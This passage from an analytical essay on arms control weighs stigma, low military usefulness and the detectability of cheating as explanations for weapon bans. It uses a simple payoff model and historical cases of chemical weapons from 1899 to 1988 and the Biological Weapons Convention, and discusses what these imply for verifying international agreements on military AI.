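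### What this view predicts for AI

If the sceptics are right, states will ban uses of AI that they see little need for and refuse to ban any they think decisive. A promise not to use AI to make biological or chemical weapons should come relatively easily, because nearly every state has already renounced the weapons themselves. States also have a selfish reason to keep terrorists from getting such help from AI. Scharre and Lamberth see the same self-interest in export agreements such as the Australia Group, whose members restrict sales of materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Members mostly comply because each wants to slow the spread of those weapons.

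States should also find it easy to promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, since few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine. Leaders may be much less willing to give up AI that detects incoming missiles faster. A sceptic would not expect a ban on AI-assisted hacking either, because intelligence agencies can use it every day without starting a war.

This view differs most clearly from the stigma view on autonomous weapons. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his criteria to them and thought states were unlikely to accept a specific rule soon, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. Such uncertainty makes governments want to keep their options open. Someone who puts stigma first might instead expect a ban, since these weapons kill directly.

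Talking about AI as a whole makes restraint even harder. According to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), President Trump said in July 2026 of the race to lead in AI, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Lamberth and Scharre warn that AI's reputation for being decisive may itself prevent agreement, even where particular military uses turn out to be worth little.

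### Whether the norm decides what is useful

The sceptical view assumes that officers can judge a weapon's usefulness separately from its reputation. Price and Tannenwald cast doubt on this in their history of gas, arguing that armies were unready to use it partly because its bad name had kept it out of their standard equipment. Watts treats wide deployment as a sign that a weapon will be hard to regulate, but he also concedes that states are unlikely to develop or deploy weapons that plainly violate the laws of war. If so, some weapons look dispensable only because the law discouraged armies from investing in them.

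Tear gas is a difficult case for the sceptics. Police in many countries use it against crowds, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare, even where the alternative may be to shoot. A writer for Just Security, an online forum on law and security, thinks emotion did more than logic or science to bring about the chemical and biological bans, and complains that the results do not always make sense. Although the writer is a critic of such bans, the complaint is evidence against the idea that states give up only what is useless.

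The sceptics' best answer is to point to weapons whose usefulness changed while the moral objection to them stayed much the same. In 1899, when dropping explosives from balloons was too inaccurate to be worth much, states agreed to a five-year ban on it. By 1907 aircraft had improved, and Watts records that France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal. Bombing a town from the air was no less cruel than before. Nuclear weapons support the same point, because a powerful taboo on using them has not led the states that have them to give them up.

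This answer works well for weapons that states consider decisive, but less well for those of moderate value. Britain defended expanding bullets in 1899 as necessary in its colonial wars. By 1907 it had accepted the ban, partly to protect its reputation, although some British officers still wanted the bullets. A sceptic can call that a small sacrifice, but the argument is circular unless there is evidence, other than Britain's decision to give up the bullets, that they had little value.

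## The view that bans depend on whether cheating can be seen

Scholars who put detection first think a government may give up even a valuable weapon if it expects to notice when a rival cheats. The United States and the Soviet Union both prized their long-range missiles, yet they capped them by treaty in the 1970s. They tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Neither stigma nor low usefulness easily explains this difference, which these scholars attribute to what each side could find out about the other.

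In its simplest form, this view holds that arms control is rare because states fear secret cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this fear can't fully explain the rarity, because a state can prove its good faith by letting foreigners inspect it. If inspection did no harm, every state that stood to gain from a deal would allow it, so the paper tries to explain why states so often refuse.

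### What inspectors learn by accident

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A team that checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. A workable deal therefore has to let a rival detect cheating without revealing enough to help it win a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. When a weapon is easy to hide and is kept close to other secrets, there may be no level of openness that satisfies both sides.

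They build a model in which one state may secretly arm while another watches it. Under a deal, the watching state offers better terms on whatever the two are disputing, and withdraws them if it detects arming. When the watcher relies on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible only if

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλ(W − V) − k

S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. In each round, secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ. W is the value to the cheater of being newly armed, V is what it gets when punished, and d is the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. The left side is the reward that a cheater risks losing, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Better monitoring raises τ, which raises the left side.

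Inspectors raise τ further, but they add another condition. The inspecting state must prefer the deal to using its inspectors' findings to attack, and the inspected state must prefer the deal to expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

If inspection exposed nothing except cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon was. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would respond to arming as quickly as it would without a deal, so it would risk nothing by signing. This contradicts the strongest sceptical claim, that states cannot ban a decisive weapon. In the model, military value prevents agreement only because a more tempting weapon needs closer inspection.

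Under the model, a total ban on possession may also be harder to monitor than a cap. A few hidden nuclear warheads make little difference if two states may each keep a hundred, but they could be decisive if both have promised to keep none. Lamberth and Scharre's finding that complete bans fare better in war does not contradict this, because it concerns the use of weapons, which is hard to hide from an enemy.

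### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the trade-off on three sets of negotiations. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as proof that it was hiding weapons. Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect his own life. The United States was covertly helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors had to see his palaces because they were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded him. Almost all the visits Iraq blocked were to sites of this kind.

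This explains Iraq's behaviour better than the idea that it had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. That assumes Washington would have left a disarmed Saddam in power, which is hard to know.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could keep count, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany was weak. Britain resisted them because they would have revealed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it. The naval limits still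 failed once Japan openly left the system, even though warships were easy to count.

The best evidence comes from the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, because the weapon and the two governments stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that were liable to be lost in satellite tracking. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it couldn't accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American stealth technology and factories. It later suggested monitoring a single production plant, using a sensor to detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders decided that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting real secrets.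 The two sides signed a treaty in 1987, knowing that some violations might go unnoticed.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also chose their cases, and a different selection might have supported the theory less.

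### Telling weapons from civilian products

Vaynman later tried to avoid the selection problem by covering every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or to carry one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual use, so this alone can't explain why some agreements fail. They look instead at two qualities of a technology.

The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. It depends on how the technology looks, whether its military and civilian versions are developed separately, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert one version into the other. A warship has big guns and armour that a freighter lacks, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones.

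The other quality is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Nuclear technology has few uses, and states usually keep it apart from everything else, so an inspector in a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft. Drones are cheap and have many uses, so an inspector in a drone factory might learn a great deal. Inspectors must look harder when distinguishability is low, and a closer inspection does more damage when integration is high because it reveals more about the state's other capabilities.

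Vaynman and Volpe identified 24 technologies and split some by period, which gave 29 episodes. They scored each episode as high or low on both qualities, then used case studies to see which agreements states had reached and what had blocked the others.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian products** | Best prospects (2 episodes): intercontinental missiles since 1970, early space technology | Agreement with little or no inspection (16 episodes): warships, aircraft, artillery |
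| **Hard to tell from civilian products** | Agreement with a narrow scope or intrusive inspection (6 episodes): nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone" (5 episodes): cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

Space technology supports the theory well because it moved from one category to another. In the 1960s, American intelligence agencies were confident that they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any provision for verification. From the 1970s, space station missions made docking and other close manoeuvres in orbit routine, and a vehicle that could repair a satellite could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove it was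 harmless. By then satellites also served so many military and commercial purposes that inspection would have exposed valuable secrets.

The talks on anti-satellite weapons were already stuck before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same two governments had signed a treaty on missiles that June, so a breakdown in superpower relations does not easily explain why the talks failed. Both countries still held back from deploying the weapons, so Vaynman and Volpe explain why formal agreements fail, but not why states show restraint without them.

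Vaynman and Volpe explain the missile treaties of the 1970s a little differently from Vaynman's earlier work with Coe, which credits satellites with making them possible after a proposed freeze failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962. The obstacle was that the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch pads for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s it was putting missiles in hardened silos and building larger rockets for space, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Satellites and the separation of missiles from space rockets probably both mattered, since the silos would have been little help if the United States couldn't see them.

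The Biological Weapons Convention is hard for the theory to explain. Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in the dead zone, and they have good reason to think it hard to monitor. Harris (2019), in *Dual Use Threats*, explains that counting stocks of germs proves little because a tiny seed stock can later grow into a large amount. Yet states did agree to ban biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe still count the case in their favour because the treaty had serious verification problems. This is a fair judgement of how well states could enforce the treaty, but it doesn't explain why they signed one that nobody could check. Stigma or the weapons' low usefulness could explain why they did.

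### Why AI looks difficult to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. The difference between military and civilian AI systems may lie deep in their code, and a state that opened the code to inspectors could reveal the workings of many of its other weapons and products. They call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable". They are extrapolating, since AI is not among their 24 technologies. They left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, as AI often does.

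Researchers on AI verification describe similar obstacles but are less pessimistic. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a state could hide or disperse its data centres, and inspectors who found one would still be far from knowing what its owner used it for. Inspectors might also see trained models and algorithms that companies guard closely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that a team sent only to confirm a site's computing power could learn about its security systems.

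Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the ideal technical checks do not exist yet, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such inspections increase transparency but reduce security, a trade-off that governments have tended to refuse. A better model may be the missile sensor of the 1980s, which was used to settle one question and revealed little else. Some proposed checks built into computer chips are meant to work similarly.

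Most of this work concerns limits on building very large AI systems, which need big data centres. A ban on using AI to design a nerve agent would be harder to monitor, because the forbidden work might run on a machine that is also doing thousands of lawful jobs. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities and watch for the effects. They admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Such a delay may be tolerable for a minor cyber attack, if the victim can identify the attacker, but hardly for the release of a contagious virus.

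### One inequality for three explanations

A simple game helps illustrate how the three explanations fit together. Its numbers are invented, and it is much cruder than Coe and Vaynman's model. Two states have agreed to give up a weapon. Each receives R in every period when both comply. A cheater receives T until its rival catches it, after which both arm openly and receive P in every period. The chance of detection in each period is p, and d is again the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one.

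A state that cheats for one period gains T − R. It also runs a risk p of losing R − P in every period afterwards, and that loss is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. It will therefore comply if

p ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

If R is 3, T is 5, P is 1 and d is 0.9, the rival needs at least an 11 per cent chance of catching a cheater in each period.

| Situation | T | R | Detection needed per period |
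|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 3 | 11% |
| Stigma or low usefulness makes cheating less attractive | 4 | 3 | 5.6% |
| Inspection exposes valuable secrets | 5 | 2 | 33% |

Suppose that spies and satellites give each state an 8 per cent chance of catching the other cheating. With the starting values, that is too low to sustain the ban. If stigma or low usefulness reduces T to 4, 8 per cent is enough and the states need no inspectors. If T stays at 5, they could invite inspectors and raise the chance to 20 per cent, which would save the ban as long as inspection did not lower R. But if inspection exposed so much that R fell to 2, they would need a 33 per cent chance, and the ban would fail despite the increase from 8 to 20 per cent.

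The three explanations can all be stated in terms of the same inequality. Those who stress stigma and those who stress low usefulness both say that T is small, because cheating brings disgrace or because the weapon isn't worth much. Those who stress detection focus on p and how much raising it worsens R. A ban that holds without inspectors is therefore weak evidence for stigma over low usefulness, since either could have lowered T. To tell them apart, historians need to know what officials thought the weapon was worth and why they rejected it.

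If T falls to 3 or below, cheating is no better than complying and the ban needs no detection. A taboo would look roughly like this in the game. Constructivists would object that leaders under a taboo don't weigh the payoffs at all, and that disgrace is more than a deduction from them. Although the game can't represent this, it can show why belief in a decisive AI advantage is so damaging. If T rises to 21, the ban holds only if cheating is sure to be detected. Above 21, even certain detection is not enough, because the cheater keeps one period's gain. Coe and Vaynman reach their more hopeful result by making each period so short that a cheater can achieve little before its rival responds.

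The response to cheating also matters. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, criticises Washington for often trying to preserve treaties by not acting on violations. If a cheater expects a weak response and P is 2 instead of 1, the chance of detection has to double to 22 per cent.

### What the game leaves out

In the game, an honest state never appears to be cheating. Coe and Vaynman make the same assumption in their main model, and say that a modest rate of false alarms would make a deal harder without changing their overall findings. With the starting numbers, however, a 5 per cent chance in each period that an honest state appears to be cheating and the deal collapses raises the detection needed from 11 to 21 per cent. False alarms are most likely where weapons and civilian products look alike, which is also where detection is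 hardest.

Coe and Vaynman's model has only two players, even when they extend it to let both sides arm, but a worldwide ban covers well over a hundred governments. If one government cheats, the others must decide who will take on the burden of responding, and each may hope that another will. Rearming in response would also end the ban for states that had complied with it.

Politics can end an agreement for reasons unrelated to cheating or secrecy. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) puts the question of whether adversaries will negotiate at all before the question of how to enforce an agreement. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year. Wasil and colleagues report that President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits,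 but each then found it harder to check on the other.

The game leaves out companies and private groups, which is the omission that matters most for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists the role of non-state developers among the common objections to the comparison. A government could keep its promise while a company under its jurisdiction released a model that helped terrorists make a pathogen. Inspectors might find no violation by the government, and the threat of renewed rivalry between states would not deter the terrorists.

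## Stigma or low usefulness: chemical weapons from 1899 to 1988

Gas is hard to hide on a battlefield, and no worldwide treaty sent inspectors to look for stockpiles until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Detection therefore explains little about why armies used gas in some wars and not in others. The remaining explanations are stigma and low usefulness. Chemical weapons are a good test of both because states broke the ban several times, yet obeyed it on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, when they had more gas than ever.

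### The Hague declaration and Ypres

The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* of 1899 committed its members not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". This wording did not cover gas released without projectiles, and arguably did not cover shells that scattered steel splinters as well as gas. The declaration also stopped applying to a war once a non-member joined either side. The United States never became a member, so on a strict reading the ban lapsed for all sides in the First World War no later than April 1917, when the Americans entered.

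Germany defended its chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915 by arguing that the gas came from cylinders and drifted over on the wind. This was probably an excuse made up afterwards. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, writes in its history of chemical warfare that the Germans first planned to load the chemicals into shells. They switched to cylinders, at the suggestion of the chemist Fritz Haber, because shells were scarce and the high command doubted that shells could spread gas over a large enough area. The defence also did not apply to a separate Hague rule against poison and poisoned weapons. According to NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, hardly anyone disputed that the gases of the First World War were poison under that rule.

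A few months earlier, before any lethal gas attack had taken place, Britain had turned down a chemical weapon for a different reason, fear of retaliation. In the winter of 1914, chemists in London offered the army an irritant for clearing dugouts. Officials thought it too mild to break the Hague rules, but they rejected it because the enemy might copy the idea.

The attacks around Ypres released 498 tons of chlorine from 20,730 cylinders and caused many thousands of casualties. The German high command seems to have regarded them as a trial, since it refused local commanders' requests for reserves to exploit any success. By early May the Allies had decided to retaliate with gas.

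### How useful gas was

All sides together used about 113,000 tons of chemical agents in the First World War. SIPRI estimates that gas caused about 1.3 million casualties and at least 91,000 deaths, though it calls its figures for most countries very rough. Russia suffered more than half of the deaths. Scharre and Lamberth stress that gas caused less than 1 per cent of the war's 17 million deaths, and think it had little effect on the outcome.

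But deaths are a poor measure of a weapon that mostly disables people. Gas caused about 11 or 12 casualties for each ton used, compared with about five for high explosive. In the British army in France, the share of battle casualties due to gas rose from 4 per cent in 1915 to 15 per cent in 1918, largely because of mustard gas, which Germany introduced in July 1917. Fewer than 2 per cent of the recorded British mustard casualties died.

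The armies' own orders are better evidence, because they show how much officers valued gas while they were using it. By July 1918 about half the ammunition in a typical German divisional dump was gas. The following month, British and American commanders in France were asking for gas in 20 to 30 per cent of their future artillery ammunition, and for more in 1919. So the claim that gas never worked is wrong, at least for trench warfare. This evidence is consistent with a narrower claim in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on a military history blog, that states gave up chemical weapons because they do not work "within our modern tactical systems". An army that wins by moving fast gains little from poisoning ground it will soon have to cross.

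### The Geneva Protocol and the wars that broke it

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole about projectiles by banning the use of gas in war by any means. It did not ban stockpiles, and governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas if attacked with it. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* explains that they also did not consider themselves bound in a war with a state outside the treaty. The protocol was therefore a promise among members not to use gas first, and each could justify a stockpile as a way to deter the others from breaking it. The United States and Japan did not join.

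Two well-armed members of such a treaty would behave the same way whether they respected it or only feared each other. A difference should appear only when one side has no gas, and states have used gas in such cases. Italy used it against the Ethiopians in 1935–36, and Japan used it against the Chinese after invading China. In 1971, SIPRI concluded that every large-scale use since the First World War had been against an enemy known to lack protective equipment or the means to retaliate.

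Later cases fit the pattern. SIPRI thought the reports of gas in the Yemeni civil war of the 1960s were inconclusive, but Scharre and Lamberth count Egypt as a user. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops in the 1980s. Scharre and Lamberth say Iran used chemical weapons too, though the evidence for this is much weaker. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people, mostly civilians.

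Other governments mostly did not punish these attacks, which is evidence against a strong taboo. In late 1940, when British commanders heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia again, the War Office ordered that "publicity should not (repeat not) be given" to any use, according to archival records cited in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994). Legro also found that the British army preferred to ignore good evidence of Japanese gas attacks in China in 1942, and that the chiefs of staff still refused to accept it in 1944. The UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war in May 1988, two months after Halabja, but its resolution did not say which country was responsible. German's dissertation, *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement*, starts from the observation that governments reacted to the sarin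 attacks in Syria differently from every earlier breach.

Britain kept silent because it feared gas warfare, not because it approved of the attacks. In 1940 the War Office feared that drawing attention to Italy's use of gas without retaliating would make Britain look afraid of a gas war and encourage Germany to start one. In 1942 the army feared that if Britain retaliated for the attacks in China, Japan might use gas without restriction in India. In both cases officials left the victims without help to protect the restraint between armed powers, which was a real norm but a much narrower one than a taboo on gas.

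### Why armies in Europe held back

By the end of the Second World War, the belligerents had far more gas than all the armies had used in the First. Estimates of wartime stocks reach 135,000 tons for the United States, 70,000 for Germany and 35,000 for Britain, while Japan had about 7,500. Germany also had nerve agents. Apart from a few isolated incidents, nobody used gas on the battlefields of Europe. Historians have offered at least five overlapping reasons.

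**Deterrence.** EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied policy, reports that Western strategists always kept gas in mind but intended to use it only if the enemy did first. The best German evidence of deterrence comes from the autumn of 1944, when Goebbels and a few other party leaders wanted to use the nerve agents. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified that he tried to talk Hitler out of it because the Allies controlled the air. Hitler hinted at a meeting that gas might stop the Soviet advance, and dropped the subject when nobody agreed. Speer was on trial for his life and had reasons to make himself look good, but fear of Allied bombers is a plausible motive for the generals' silence.

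Deterrence explains American restraint less well in the Pacific. Japan had only a small fraction of the American stock, and officers of the US Chemical Warfare Service estimated that bombing Japan with gas could cause five to ten million casualties. American leaders became more willing to use gas in 1945, but the atomic bomb was ready first. Until Germany surrendered, they also had reason to fear that using gas in the Pacific would lead to its use in Europe, so they had little retaliation to fear only in about the last three months of the war.

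**Unreadiness.** Germany lacked enough protective equipment to start a gas war when it invaded Poland and France, and it stored much of its chemical agent in bulk instead of in shells and bombs. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds that early victories with ordinary weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials led Germany to give gas a lower priority. Starting a gas war also required far more weapons than retaliating. American planners for the invasion of Japan wanted 32,000 tons of chemical weapons for sixty days of retaliation, and four times as much to strike first. Unreadiness is a good explanation for why gas was not used in 1939 and 1940 but a poor one for 1944, and it leaves open why armies had not prepared.

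**Military culture.** Legro's answer is organisational culture, by which he means a military's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. His 1994 article compares three practices that governments condemned as inhumane between the wars and wanted to avoid in 1939: submarine attacks on merchant ships, bombing of civilians, and gas. All three carried a stigma, and he says the belligerents thought all three militarily significant, but only gas stayed out of use.

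His evidence is how armed forces reacted to accidents. In September 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jaslo and killed several German soldiers. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack, and General Halder, the chief of staff, stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari in Italy that was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The raid killed some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through contaminated air and water, and the Allies at first concealed that gas was involved. At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied chemical depot and a cloud drifted towards the German lines, but the German commander accepted his opponent's word that it was an accident. By contrast, after stray bombs fell on London in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin. The Royal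 Air Force had built itself around strategic bombing, whereas neither the British nor the German army liked gas much. British officers remembered civilian chemists interfering in the First World War, and German officers wanted speed.

Legro tests four theories against seven incidents or sets of incidents. The theory based on culture predicts all seven correctly. The usual view of military organisations, that they favour escalation wherever they have a routine for it, gets three right. Theories based on the confusion of battle and on fear of a surprise attack each make a clear prediction for six and get two right. Legro chose the cases and judged the cultures himself, knowing the outcomes, so the scores are less decisive than they look.

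His theory resembles low usefulness, but it concerns what officers *believed* was useful. A British report of January 1940 on spraying trials called gas "a potential weapon of great value", but the air force did not want to give up bomb loads for it. In 1944 the chiefs of staff said that explosives and incendiaries were known to work, although the bombing campaign was falling short of what they had promised. SIPRI also thinks the general staffs' lack of interest may have been the most important constraint. If so, fear of retaliation mattered less, because the staffs had little desire to use chemical weapons.

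Price argues that stigma helped to produce both the fear and the lack of interest. In an essay on the history site Bunk, he attributes the special status of gas to moral argument, repeated agreements, lucky timing and, perhaps most of all, the tradition of non-use itself. SIPRI offers some support, suggesting that public hostility between the wars may have slowed the development of chemical weapons inside the armed forces.

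Scharre and Lamberth borrow a related point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies who cannot talk to each other need an obvious limit. "No gas" is obvious, while "some gas" would have left each side guessing how much, where and against whom. Rules on bombing had no equally clear limit, because factories and railways stood in the middle of cities. This explains how armies held to the same limit on gas without much moral feeling, although the long campaign against gas may have made that limit obvious.

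**Leaders' personal aversion.** President Roosevelt was openly hostile to gas. By one account he rejected a plan, approved by his military chiefs, to shell Iwo Jima with it, but SIPRI warns that others have strongly questioned the story. General Tojo turned down the Japanese army staff's request to use gas in the Marianas, and Speer recalled that Hitler had always rejected gas warfare. Yet Hitler's government murdered millions of people in the Holocaust, many of them in gas chambers, with carbon monoxide and the pesticide Zyklon B. The victims had no masks and could not retaliate. Germany's restraint on the battlefield therefore can't be evidence that its leaders had a moral taboo against killing people with gas.

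Allied leaders may also have received too much credit. Schmidt, in *Preparing for Poison Warfare*, argues that scholars have not fully acknowledged how close Allied forces came to a full-scale chemical attack in several theatres. If he is right, the fact that they never launched one owed more to circumstances than a taboo explanation implies.

### What people think of gas when nobody is listening

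Governments' private papers show what a few officials thought, and surveys can show what soldiers and voters thought. In 1944 the US Army questioned a representative sample of its enlisted men in Hawaii, and *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses the declassified answers. Some 24 per cent favoured using gas against Japan first, and another 67 per cent favoured it only in retaliation, which leaves about 9 per cent who did not favour using it in either case. Two-thirds of the soldiers thus held roughly the position of the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had not ratified, against an enemy that had already used gas on the Chinese.

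Men whom the army had exposed to tear gas in training supported chemical weapons less than the others did. The study takes this as a sign that physical experience can strengthen a taboo. The exposure may also have given the men a clearer idea of what retaliation would be like.

In ordinary surveys, people may conceal opinions they are ashamed of. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, tried to avoid this by using list experiments on Americans. In a list experiment, researchers give one randomly chosen group a list of harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, here one supporting the use of chemical weapons. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who hold the sensitive view, without anyone having to admit it. If,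 for example, the averages were 1.5 and 1.8, the estimate would be that about 30 per cent support use. Researchers can then compare that estimate with what people say when asked directly.

In three experiments, Blair and colleagues found that 10 to 17 per cent of Americans misreport their view of chemical weapons when asked directly. They use the term "insincere norm-holders" for people who oppose the weapons in public but support them in private.

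Both sides can use this result. People hide an opinion only when it carries some disgrace, so the stigma exists and affects what people say. But for perhaps one American in seven, it affects only what they say. Iraq's denials in the 1980s look like the same behaviour by a government. In an article for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), the researchers warn that hidden supporters could vote for a president who wanted to use chemical weapons, and that a shock to national security could weaken the norm, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 weakened the norm against torture. However, the experiments are weak evidence of what generals would do, and they measure attitudes long after armies had lost interest in gas.

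### What would tell the two explanations apart

A decisive case for stigma would be an army that had gas, believed it would help, faced an enemy that could not retaliate with gas, and still refused to use it because it considered doing so shameful. The wars of this period can be sorted by the condition that is easiest to observe.

| War | Could the other side reply in kind? | Lethal gas used? |
|---|---|---|
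| First World War | Yes, within months | Yes |
| Italy in Ethiopia | No | Yes |
| Japan in China | No | Yes |
| Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Hardly at all |
| United States against Japan, 1945 | Barely | No |
| Egypt in Yemen | No | Yes |
| United States in Indochina | No | No confirmed case |
| Iraq against Iran | Barely, at first | Yes |

The enemy's ability to retaliate predicts the result in five of the eight cases in the table. The First World War is one of the three exceptions, but it is weak evidence because nobody in 1915 knew what a gas war would be like. Stigma could have made the difference only in the other two, the American cases.

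Indochina is the better of the two cases. SIPRI reports that irritants such as tear gas were used there on a scale approaching that of the First World War, so American commanders clearly found some gas useful. They also had nerve agents, but the evidence does not show that they used them. Someone who stresses low usefulness can reply that lethal gas was a poor weapon among villages the Americans were supposed to be defending, or that the Soviet Union might have supplied it to the other side. Even so, if stigma mattered, we would expect the Americans to use tear gas but not nerve gas.

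The evidence from the Pacific is less clear. General Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, favoured using gas against the caves and tunnels of Okinawa, and after the war Japanese officers said it would have helped the Americans greatly on Iwo Jima. But when the Chemical Warfare Service demonstrated gas on copies of Japanese cave defences, the War Department's staff was not impressed. According to one story, the military chiefs wanted to use gas on Iwo Jima and the president refused. If historians could confirm the story, it would be nearly decisive evidence that stigma, rather than low usefulness, prevented the use of gas there.

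Statistical studies have not settled the question. Kovačević, Afrimadona and Claar compared norms and deterrence as explanations, using data on wars between states, and found that a powerful norm was the most convincing reason for the decline of chemical warfare. *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, a reply in the same journal, objects that they presented some data inaccurately and neglected other explanations. There are so few uses to count that reclassifying one or two wars could change the answer.

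Price's claim that stigma made gas useless by keeping armies from investing in it is the hardest part of his case to test. Legro's comparison counts against the strong form of that claim. The public feared and condemned bombers in the 1930s at least as much as gas, but the Royal Air Force built its plans around them. Stigma seems to have held back investment in gas, which most officers already disliked, but to have had little effect on bombers, which they believed in. On this evidence, officers' low opinion of gas's usefulness and fear of retaliation explain most of the restraint before 1988. Stigma explains why violators lied, and perhaps why the United States went no further than tear gas in Indochina.

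## A ban without inspection: the Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons are a better test of how much a ban depends on inspection than gas warfare is. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop or keep weapons that can be made in an ordinary-looking laboratory, and no inspectors check that they obey. Vaynman and Volpe's theory does not explain why governments signed such a treaty. One reason is that the United States had already decided to give the weapons up.

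### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

By 1969 the United States had spent more than 25 years developing biological weapons. It had a research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a factory in Arkansas and stocks of several agents, including anthrax. The programme was becoming a political liability. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test range in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and other governments were criticising the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

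President Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons. The White House ordered one in May 1969, which Nixon said was the first in over 15 years. Most of the civilian officials involved and a panel of the president's scientific advisers favoured renouncing biological weapons, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them.

Officials had doubts about how useful the weapons were. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, so they cannot stop an attack that has already begun. Their effect depends on the weather, and a contagious disease might spread to friendly troops. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

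The other main argument was that the weapons could spread to other countries. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, warned that American research was pioneering a cheap weapon that poorer countries could turn against the United States. That fear made sense only if the weapons could work. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s gave American leaders reason to think they could, because aircraft had spread live agents over large areas of sea and infected test animals. But the United States needed such weapons less than a country without nuclear weapons would.

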